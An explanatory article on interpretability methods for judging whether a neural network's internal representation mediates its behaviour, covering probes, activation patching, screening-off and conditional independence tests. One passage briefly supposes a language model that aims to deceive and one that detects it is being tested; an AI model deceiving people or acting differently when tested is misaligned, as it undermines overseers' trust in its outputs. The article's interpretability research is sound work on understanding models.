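# How to tell whether an internal representation mediates a neural network's behaviour

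## What it means for a representation to mediate behaviour

A neural network uses many simple mathematical steps to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The intermediate steps produce long lists of numbers. A representation is a part of those numbers that stands for some property of the input or of the world, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A representation mediates the network's behaviour when the input affects the representation, which in turn affects the output. The term comes from causal analysis, where a mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect.

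Researchers can record and overwrite any of a neural network's internal numbers, but they still find it hard to tell which ones affect the output. These numbers hold far more information about the input than the output depends on, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a particular representation lies on the path from input to output.

### Networks, activations and interventions

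A neural network can be pictured as a chain of functions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the chain at some internal point. The upstream part takes the input s and computes a list of d numbers, h(s), which is the network's activation at that point. The downstream part takes h(s) and computes the output. The activation is computed afresh for each input, whereas the network's weights, which define the functions in the chain, are fixed by training and stay the same from run to run.

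An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space gives each of the d numbers a fixed weight, and the weighted sum measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one number gets all the weight. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. Many researchers now assume that networks encode properties along directions or in small subspaces, and that these need not line up with individual neurons.

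Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small ordinary network then processes the numbers at each token. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as its input. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the prediction "Louisiana" depends only on the numbers at the last token after the last layer, so any information it uses from "Orleans" has to reach that token. Researchers often look for a representation in the residual stream at one layer and one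 token.

To find out what an activation contains, they use a probe: a simple classifier or regression that they train, separately from the network, to predict a property from the activation alone. The information in question has an exact measure. If Z is the property and h the activation, the mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where the entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain Z is to begin with and H(Z | h) how uncertain it remains once one knows h. A probe's expected error, in the usual cross-entropy measure, can never fall below H(Z | h). A probe with a low error therefore guarantees, as Harding notes, that the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus that error. A bad probe guarantees nothing, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for that kind of probe.

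Unlike a probe, an intervention changes an activation in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the basic kind as replacing the mechanism that normally computes a variable with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. If the constant is zero, the intervention is a form of ablation; if it is the value the same variable took on another input, the intervention is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate activation patching with landmarks. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores a component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation substituted. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome",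 the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

### Carrying information, using it, and being the only route

Three claims about a representation are easy to confuse: that the activations carry information about a property, that the network uses this information, and, strongest of all, that the output depends on the input only through the representation.

An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a language model trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%, so the activations carry information about the state of the board. But the activations might hold only a record of the moves so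 far. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could work out the board from that record, even if the board state played no part in the model's choice of moves. Distinguishing these possibilities requires editing the activation and checking whether the moves change accordingly.

In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish useful information, which is relevant to the task, from usable information, which is in a format the system can use. Neither implies the other. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful for almost anything an animal does but takes a lot of further processing to extract. A rat in a maze may have the texture of the walls in an easily decodable form but not need it. Baker and colleagues hold that even when a simple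 linear probe decodes relevant information, this shows only that the system could use it. Some language models contain perfectly readable information that they don't use, and the removal criterion was developed partly in response to such cases.

A network can use a representation without that representation being the only route from input to output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define a cut as a set of places in the network whose activations determine the output, given the things, such as the weights, that are the same for both inputs being compared. In an ordinary transformer, all the token positions of one layer form a cut for two inputs of the same length, but a single position usually does not. In their example, the model has to judge a film from a review, and the two reviews being compared differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the activation at just one of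 these words in an early layer shifts the answer about half as much as patching the whole layer, because the network uses the activations at both words and the unpatched one still influences the output.

A whole layer is automatically the only route to the output, and so is the input. This alone doesn't explain how the network works, because a layer mixes everything that affects the output with a great deal that does not. Claiming that something is the only route becomes informative when the claim is about a small part of the activations and specifies what property that part represents. In statistical terms, it is then a claim of conditional independence, which is how the screening-off criterion treats it.

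### Harding's criteria and the dispute over misrepresentation

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that on this usage anything that comes causally between input and output is a representation, and the word stops explaining anything. Philosophers of cognitive science generally ask for more. Harding took three conditions that many of them accept and worked out how to test each one on a language model. She considers the whole pattern of activations that a network produces over the inputs of some task, and says that the pattern represents a property Z if the following hold:

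- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent Z.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and stops short of calling them necessary and sufficient.

Harding tests for information by checking whether a successful probe can be found. Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the downstream part of the network decodes the property Z, if it does. Harding therefore considers all the successful probes of a kind that the downstream part could plausibly implement. The test is to intervene on the activation so that every one of these probes becomes less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give the same outputs as before. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using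 the information. The requirement about other properties guards against false positives. An edit meant to remove grammatical number might also scramble the activation's information about sentence structure, and a drop in performance would then not show that the network was using number.

To test for misrepresentation, one makes the opposite intervention, changing the activation so that the probes come closer to the true value of Z, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" corrects the verdict, that supports the explanation. She wants the criterion because misrepresenting a property should explain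 a system's failures, just as using information about the property helps to explain its successes.

Yetman thinks the misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary, because accuracy neither guarantees success nor is required for it. A driver with a correct map of Toronto who lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. Whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it, so on Yetman's view misrepresentation alone explains no failure and has no place in a test of what counts as a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein also drop the criterion, but for a different reason. They are concerned with representations of truth, and anything that can mark a claim as true can mark a false claim as true, so listing the possibility of error separately is redundant for their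 purposes.

Geiger and colleagues defend the criterion and show how demanding it is. Their example is a task that includes judging whether two faces have the same expression. An explicit algorithm for the task has a variable that records "same" or "different". If both faces are smiling and someone sets the variable to "different", the variable is clearly wrong and makes the final answer wrong too. It is harder to say whether a trained network has made a mistake. Suppose the network behaves like the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different expressions as the same. One could say that it represents sameness and gets this pair wrong, or that it correctly represents a slightly odd property that covers every pair with matching expressions plus this one. The second description fits the network better, so calling the result a mistake requires preferring the simpler algorithm to the more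 accurate one. Geiger and colleagues accept that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on such a preference.

Baker and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from neuroscience. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by correlation alone, the area correctly represents "face or face-like object". Its response to outlets is a mistake only if we assume the area has a function, such as finding other people.

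Yetman's maps count against explaining success or failure by accuracy alone, but they don't solve the problem of the outlets, which is that without some standard of error there is no fact about which of two closely correlated properties an activation stands for. This problem matters less for mediation than for a theory of meaning, because an activation can be on the route from input to output whether its proper label is "face" or "face-like object". The question returns only when someone names the mediator. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the criterion more practical. In their paraphrase, representations result from features of the input, cause the model's behaviour, and can be intervened on. A property can be misrepresented if one can patch information about it into an activation that lacks that information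 and so make the model more likely to treat the input as having the property. Read this way, the criterion already describes an experiment on mediation, and it is similar to the replacement criterion.

### A three-unit example

Makelov and colleagues devised a network small enough to check by hand, and it serves well for comparing the criteria. They let the input x be any real number; here it is either −1 or +1. The network computes three hidden units, h = (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and from these the output

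y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

The network copies its input. When x = +1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x = −1, the hidden units are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.

| Unit | Value | Weight on the output | Part in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | 0 | carries x but has no influence |
| h2 | always 0 | 2 | has influence but is silent |
| h3 | x | 1 | passes x on to the output |

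The unit h1 fully encodes the input, but nothing downstream depends on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h2 dormant because it is zero on both inputs, although changing it would move the output twice as much as the same change in h3. Only h3 carries information about the input to the output. It has the same value as h1 on both inputs and differs only in being connected to the output.

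From the weights, h3 looks like the obvious mediator, and one would expect a good criterion to pick it out. But Makelov and colleagues warn that the division into a disconnected, a dormant and a working part depends on describing the hidden layer by these three units. If one rotates the axes, other directions fill these three roles.

### Localised, distributed, factorised and joint representations

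The example is unusually simple because its representation is localised, meaning that a single neuron or component carries the property by itself. Localised representations are the easiest case for any method that changes one component at a time.

A distributed representation is spread across many neurons, none of which represents the property alone. It may still be simple in different coordinates. For example, if a property lies along a direction that gives a thousand neurons equal weight, a change of coordinates can align that direction with a single axis.

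A factorised representation gives each part of the world its own subspace, such as one for an object's colour and another for its shape. A researcher can then read or change the colour without affecting the shape. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) study the case where the subspaces are orthogonal.

A joint representation encodes combinations of parts, so no subspace encodes colour alone or shape alone. It might have one coordinate for red squares, another for red circles and another for blue squares. Changing the object from red to blue would then require changing different coordinates depending on its shape. A joint representation takes many more dimensions than a factorised one, but it can represent correlations between the parts that a factorised one loses.

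### Claims that a model knows, intends or suspects something

People who build and oversee language models increasingly describe them in mental terms, often on the basis of a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a case in which the probes did not support such a description. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"). The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

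A probe that passed this test would still show only that the activations carry information about whether the statement is true. To say that a model knows something, in a sense that bears on its honesty, we must show that its output depends on that information. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to deceive also does better with an accurate picture of the facts, so we cannot tell whether a model uses the information just by checking whether its output is true.

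They also imagine a language model that interviews job applicants, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. The reasons may be respectable even though the recommendation depends on the applicant's race or gender. The model's activations will very likely carry information about both qualifications and gender, so finding either there doesn't show that it affected the recommendation. An employer or a court would want to know which of them the model used to reach its recommendation.

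Describing a model in mental terms requires more than mediation. Baker and colleagues note that philosophical accounts of knowledge generally require some justification as well as a true representation, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs, desires and intentions require stable dispositions to act. But mental terms mean little without mediation. Suppose a probe can always detect from a model's activations whether a conversation is a test. If nothing the model does depends on that information, saying that the model "suspects" a test means only that the probe works.

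### Four positions

There are four main proposals for what it takes to show that a representation mediates behaviour.

- Screening-off: once one knows the representation, the input tells nothing more about the output.
- Removal: the behaviour fails when the representation is gone.
- Share of effect: one measures how much of the input's influence on the output passes through a component, so that mediation becomes a matter of degree.
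- Replacement: swapping in the value that the representation has on another input changes the output in the way a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

Screening-off is a condition on how the network behaves without intervention, and one can look for violations just by recording ordinary runs. The other three involve changing something during a run, which raises the question of whether the altered network still works as the original did.

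## The screening-off criterion: the output depends on the input only through the representation

The idea of screening off comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956). Reichenbach wanted to explain why events that don't cause each other sometimes occur together more often than chance would predict. One of his examples is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to the example. The food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls seriously ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, although two unrelated illnesses would coincide on only 2.9%. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability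 that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43%. The state of the food screens off one illness from the other, because once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that he is ill doesn't change the probability that she is, which is 80% if it was tainted and 10% if it wasn't.

Reichenbach also used screening-off to define when one event lies causally between two others. If a switch lights a lamp only by sending a current through a wire, someone who knows whether the current is flowing learns nothing more about the lamp from the position of the switch. The screening-off criterion applies this idea to a neural network, with the input as the switch, the representation as the current and the output as the lamp.

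### The condition and how to test it

Let X be the network's input, Y its output and M the candidate representation. M screens off X from Y if, for every combination of values that can occur,

P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | M).

Information theory turns this into a single number, the conditional mutual information, which has to be zero:

I(X; Y | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | X, M) = 0.

It measures how many bits the input adds, on average, to what M already reveals about the output.

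In most networks the input determines the output, so H(Y | X, M) is zero. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | M) then equals H(Y | M), so M screens off the input exactly when M determines the output. If two inputs share the same M but produce different outputs, M does not screen off the input. A language model usually samples its next token from a probability distribution, and in that case M has to determine the distribution.

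Few interesting representations meet the condition exactly, so in practice we allow a small remainder, I(X; Y | M) ≤ ε. The remainder is an average, so very different situations can produce the same value. Suppose the output is "yes" or "no", each equally likely, and the remainder is 0.01 bits. M might leave the output slightly uncertain for every input, or it might determine the output for 99% of inputs and give no information about it for the other 1%.

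In a typical test, one records X (or some property of it), M and Y on many inputs, then measures how strongly X and Y are associated among inputs with the same or similar M. Next, one shuffles the values of X among those inputs, which destroys any such association, and measures again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original association is stronger than almost all of the shuffled ones, M doesn't screen off X from Y.

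This kind of test treats mediation as the null hypothesis, so a poorly designed test favours a claim of mediation. If the test uses few inputs, or a statistic that misses the relevant kind of dependence, it will usually find no violation even when there is one. A claim of mediation therefore needs evidence that the test would have detected a violation large enough to matter.

### Why the representation must be small and meaningful

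A whole layer of a feedforward network always meets the condition, and so does the input itself. If f1 is everything up to and including the layer and f2 is everything after it, then M = f1(x) and the output is f2(M). This is true for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so a whole layer passing the test is no evidence of what the network has learned.

The activation at a single token position in a transformer usually fails this criterion. In the film-review example, two reviews with the same adjective but different verbs can have the same activation at the adjective in an early layer and still receive different verdicts. If the verb comes after the adjective, moving to a later layer doesn't help, because attention in these models carries information only forwards through the text. Similarly, if two events in Reichenbach's setting have two separate common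 causes, someone who knows only one of the causes should still expect the events to be correlated because of the other.

The activations at a single position can also pass the screening-off test for a bad reason. If the activations at the last token differ even slightly for every possible prompt, they identify the prompt and therefore determine the output. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a representation that assigns each sentence its own integer. The integers have exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, although nobody would say that they represent grammar or sentiment.

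So anyone claiming that M mediates the behaviour must name a property and also rule out that M encodes the whole input. Limiting the number of dimensions isn't enough, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode an entire sentence. One must also limit the complexity of the function that reads M.

### World models as computations that pass through a simple map

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) include both demands in their definition of a network that contains and uses a model of the world, in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They don't consider perfect performance sufficient, because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and calling that table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

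Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. An observation function α, the robot's camera, turns the state of the room into the network's input X. The network computes an internal activation Z and then an output Y, which drives the motors. The network has a world model if some simple function g reads from Z a simplified state M, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, and this agrees with what a simple description φ1 of the real room would give. The full scheme adds an aspect A of the output that one wants to explain:

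```
X ──f1──> Z ──f2──> Y
^         |         |
α         g         h
|         v         v
W ──φ1──> M ──φ2──> A
```

The diagram commutes when every route from one corner to another gives the same result. The left half commutes if g(f1(α(w))) = φ1(w) for every state w of the world. This means that reading M from the network gives the same answer as describing the world directly. The right half commutes if h(f2(z)) = φ2(g(z)), which means that M is enough to work out A. When A is the entire output, Li and colleagues call the model causally complete. This is the screening-off criterion for a deterministic network, written with functions instead of probabilities.

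Without further conditions, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because one could choose any g and define M as its output. Li and colleagues therefore restrict g and φ1 to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear maps for g and judgements that a person can make quickly for φ1. Alignment maps need such restrictions too, because a flexible enough map can make almost any claim about a network come out true.

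They then exclude two cases where a world model exists but is unremarkable. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could have read M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so finding a linear map of geography inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the model learned it. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of an n-dimensional dynamical system. A network that receives a long enough series of such measurements may therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system when the input already contained it in a slightly different form.

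A world model counts as emergent only if no simple function can read M from the output. A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews is bound to contain information about sentiment.

Causal completeness is a demanding condition for a large model. Li and colleagues think it may be achievable for networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. Their weaker condition replaces the whole output with the aspect A. In their example, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked the sentiment of the text. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. The neuron largely determines whether a person will judge the text to be positive, though it doesn't determine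 the next character. The weaker condition makes screening-off much more useful, because one can ask what carries the sentiment of a text without also explaining its spelling. The aspect has to vary from input to input, because any M would meet the condition if the aspect were constant.

Li and colleagues intend all these equations to hold approximately, and add that a good approximation is evidence of a world model that only partly explains the behaviour. The Othello network, for example, has a readable board state but also relies on various brittle rules of thumb. It also illustrates the problem with single tokens, because editing the board state at the last token of one layer changed the predicted moves less reliably than repeating the edit over several layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the unedited earlier tokens, which still supplied information about the real board.

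### Why an unused copy passes

The three-unit example shows the criterion's main weakness. The hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is y = 2·h2 + h3. If x is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the output carries one bit of information.

- Knowing h2 reveals nothing, because it is always zero. The input still has everything to add, so I(X; Y | h2) = 1 bit.
- Knowing h3 reveals the output completely, so I(X; Y | h3) = 0.
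- Knowing h1 also reveals the output completely, so I(X; Y | h1) = 0.

The criterion correctly rejects h2 and accepts h3, but it also accepts h1, which has no influence on the output. No amount of data would help, because h1 and h3 are equal on every input.

A barometer reading can likewise screen off a cause from its effect without mediating between them. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in the mercury and a storm. If the barometer were perfectly reliable, anyone who knew its reading would learn nothing more about the storm from the pressure itself. The reading would therefore screen off the pressure from the storm, even though breaking the barometer would not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that an event can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common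 cause.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical activation that has two parts. One part contains a world model, but the rest of the network uses only the other part. They consider this a real risk, because when Z has many dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out a simple fact about the world whether or not the network uses it. They propose checking the right half of the diagram on activations that no input produces, which in practice requires an intervention.

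In the three-unit network, this distinguishes h1 from h3. The input −1 gives the hidden units (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. Setting h1 alone to +1 leaves the output at −1, so h1 no longer predicts it. Setting h3 alone to +1 changes the output to +1, as the claim about h3 requires. But h3 also fails the criterion if all activations are allowed. Setting h2 to 1 on the same input gives an output of 2 − 1 = 1 while h3 is still −1. The only quantity that predicts the output for every setting of the hidden units is 2·h2 + h3, which is the output itself. Adding interventions to the criterion therefore requires deciding which unusual activations count, and researchers disagree about that.

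### Minimality and natural latents

Another possible remedy is to require that M contain no more information than it needs to screen off the input. This disqualifies the input and most whole layers, but it doesn't help with h1, which contains exactly the same information as h3. In a deterministic network, any M that screens off the input must determine the output, and the output itself also screens off the input. The output is therefore the smallest mediator, but identifying it doesn't explain how the network computes it. So minimality needs a further condition, such as Li and colleagues' requirement that M not be readable from the output.

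The theory of natural latents makes minimality precise, though for a different purpose. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The agents make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the first agent can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever one the second agent uses. Such a guarantee would let two people, or a person and an AI system, translate between their concepts.

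Their answer has two parts. Let X1, …, Xn be the observations, divided for instance by place or time, and let Λ be the latent variable.

- Mediation: the observations are independent of each other once one knows Λ. If the observations are rolls of a die that may be loaded, the die's bias is a mediator, because previous rolls are no help in predicting the next one to someone who knows the bias.
- Redundancy: each observation on its own is enough to work out Λ. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame reveals its colour.

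A natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium, satisfies both conditions. The temperature can be found from any large region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are independent.

Both conditions have approximate versions. For mediation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the true distribution is from one in which the observations are independent given Λ. For two observations, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information above. For redundancy, the entropy H(Λ | Xi) must be at most ε for every i.

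Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. With two observations, this holds because information present in both X1 and X2 makes them dependent. A mediator must account for all of the dependence between them, so it must contain that information. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, and any two natural latents over the same observations contain the same information.

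The first agent's guarantee holds only if her latent variable is natural. X1 and X2 are each trivially a mediator between X1 and X2, so the second agent might use either. The first agent's variable must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which makes it redundant by definition. Natural latents don't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value.

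These conditions apply to variables in a model of the world and don't determine whether a network's output depends on a variable. A mediator in this sense needn't lie on a causal path between the observations. The die's bias, for example, isn't on a causal path from one roll to the other. If the two observations are the network's input and output, the natural latent is again the output. The theory is more relevant to predicting which variables a network might represent than to finding which ones it uses. Research on whether networks represent conditionally independent parts of the world in separate subspaces addresses a similar question.

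### Tests of whether a classifier uses a feature

In 2020, researchers at Jena in Germany began applying conditional independence to trained networks to find out whether a classifier uses a feature that people have defined, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion. Intervening on such a feature is difficult because there are many ways to make a symmetrical lesion asymmetrical, and most would also change its area, colour or outline.

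Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), note that a feature and a prediction may be associated only because both depend on the true class. An image of a cat tends to contain whiskers and to receive the prediction "cat", even if the network ignores whiskers. In their causal model of supervised learning, the true class is the only possible common cause of the feature and the prediction. If the class label fails to screen off the feature from the prediction, so that the two are still dependent among images of the same class, they conclude that the feature influences the prediction.

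Reimers and colleagues checked the method on images of a box or a cross with added noise. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so a network could have used any of them. They built a network with a single small filter that could detect only one pattern and that they could inspect afterwards. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the output (coefficients of determination above 0.97). Given the class, only the pattern that matched the filter was still statistically dependent on the output; the p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

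The method also gave plausible results on real photographs. One classifier for 80 kinds of object used the object's size for 73 of them, its vertical position for 51 and its horizontal position for only 10. Its training had included randomly mirrored images, which would make horizontal position less useful. A skin-lesion classifier used symmetry to recognise seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to recognise melanoma. For two species of sparrow, Reimers and colleagues found no sign that the classifier used the yellow patch near the eye or the white throat that birdwatchers use to tell them apart. The test used only 120 images, so it might easily have missed a moderate effect.

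Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, extended the work to the features dermatologists look for in skin lesions and to known sources of bias. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), Penzel, Reimers and colleagues tracked the use of features during training. They ran three tests, two based on kernels (a way of detecting non-linear dependence) and one on distances between neighbouring data points, and took the majority result. In an artificial task where only two of the 100 input numbers mattered, the network at first appeared to use 26. The count fell to three while the network was no more accurate than a linear classifier, and to the correct two once it had learned the non-linear boundary between the classes.

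On a task with handwritten digits, the neighbour-based test flagged nearly every feature as used throughout training. The other two tests gave different results, and Penzel and colleagues treated this as a failure of the neighbour-based test. In their melanoma study, a network trained from scratch and one pre-trained on ordinary photographs both used the patient's age, sex and skin colour and the presence of coloured patches in the picture. Among the medical features, the pre-trained network relied more on an irregular border, while the one trained from scratch relied more on structures visible under a dermatoscope.

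In the melanoma study, both networks appeared to use each image's serial number in the archive, which they never received. Penzel and colleagues think the number stood in for the image's source collection, since the numbers are consecutive. A positive result can therefore mean that the network uses something else that varies with the feature within a class. The original causal model hides this possibility with the assumption that the network's other features are independent of the one under test. Reimers and colleagues had concluded that a feature that passes the test causes the prediction. Penzel and colleagues say more cautiously that the method can detect a flow of information but can't show that changing the feature would change the prediction.

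*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) contains an example of the same ambiguity. Two models judged from drone images whether a cauliflower was ready to harvest. Both used the diameter of the head, as farmers do, and the brightness of the image, but neither used the plant's position in the field. One model also used the date of the recording. Brightness and date were related through the weather, so it is hard to say which of them that model relied on.

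All these studies treat the network as a black box, so they can't locate a representation, but they can help researchers decide whether to look for one. If a network's output shows no trace of a feature beyond what the label explains, there may be little point in searching the activations for a representation of it.

### Conditional independence cannot be tested without further assumptions

Penzel and colleagues took a majority verdict because no test of conditional independence works in general for continuous variables, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test keeps its rate of false alarms below 5% for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given M, it will detect any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random.

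*Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because a conditionally independent distribution can imitate any dependent sample as closely as one likes. For example, if X and Y are clearly dependent given M, one can change the digits of M far beyond the decimal point so that they encode the value of X. An instrument of limited precision can't detect the change, but M now determines X, so X gives no further information about Y once M is known. Ordinary independence doesn't have this problem, and valid tests for it exist even for small samples.

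The theorem matters more for a representation than for the Jena group's class labels. With a few classes, one can collect many images of each and test for ordinary independence within each class. But an activation is a list of continuous numbers, and two inputs almost never produce exactly the same list, so this approach doesn't work for activations. An activation's smallest digits could also plausibly encode the input, since a network computes its activations from the input and may never discard the details.

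Every usable test therefore makes assumptions. Fröhlich and colleagues describe three established approaches:

- Kernel tests predict X from M and Y from M, and look for dependence in what is left over. They are valid if these predictions are good enough.
- Model-X tests assume that one knows, or can closely approximate, how X is distributed for each value of M.
- Local permutation tests shuffle X among data points with similar values of M. They assume that the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly as M changes.

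One method for testing conditional independence trains neural networks to find the features in which conditional dependence would be strongest. It improves on kernel tests for large data sets, but its guarantees depend on how well the networks learn those features.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most users of these tests because they can rerun the network. They can set M to the same value in runs on two different inputs and see whether the outputs still differ, instead of waiting for two inputs that happen to share a value of M. This replaces an assumption about smoothness with one about what the altered network is doing.

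### Conditional probes on language models

One can also restrict how information may be read. Hewitt and colleagues measure usable information, meaning what a given class V of predictors can extract. Their replacement for entropy, H_V(Y | R), is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from R. The usable information that R adds to a baseline B is then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

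To estimate it, one trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the second probe's error from the first's. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to measure what the later layers of the language model RoBERTa add to the identity of the word itself. They found that part-of-speech information already obvious from the word faded in the later layers, but information that required context persisted much deeper into the network. Before they took the word into account, part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade.

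The same subtraction gives a workable test for screening-off. The baseline is now M, the added representation is the whole activation, and the target is the network's output. If a probe given both M and the whole activation does no better than a probe given M alone, M screens off the rest of the activation, at least for predictors of that kind. The arbitrary integers that identify sentences would now fail, as they should, because a linear probe can predict almost nothing from them, but an unused copy would still pass.

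In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of an ordinary probe by predicting the activations from a set of human-defined features. Leaving out one feature at a time shows how much each adds beyond the others. This handles correlated features, such as word identity and grammatical category, better than an ordinary probe does. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, so it can't establish what role a feature plays in the network's computations.

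Conditioning can greatly change a probe's apparent result. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes on the middle layers of language models to predict the model's loss on the next token. Such a probe might help catch errors, or it might only duplicate the confidence already visible in the model's output. For GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the size of the activation. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the correlation.

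The model's confidence partly screens off the middle layer from its errors. In some models, the middle layer still helped detect errors after accounting for confidence. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence alone had missed. In other models, little correlation remained between the middle layer and errors. Among the Pythia models, which share a training recipe but differ in size and shape, the remaining correlation was about 0.10 for those with 24 layers and 16 attention heads and between 0.21 and 0.38 for the other configurations.

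Carmichael also controlled for what a small network could predict about the loss from the final layer, and in some models part of the correlation remained. If anything, this is evidence against the model relying on a sign of error in the middle layer, because information that can be read there but not at the end seems to have been lost on the way to the output, or at least to have become harder to read. Carmichael says that the measure shows what a linear probe can extract and doesn't show what the model's own computation uses.

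### Networks built so that every path passes through a concept layer

One can build a network that guarantees screening-off instead of testing for it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's markings, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds a concept bottleneck to a trained network, which stays fixed. One new component turns the original network's last internal activation into one vector per concept, and another computes the output from these vectors. No connection bypasses the vectors, so the input has no direct effect on the output.

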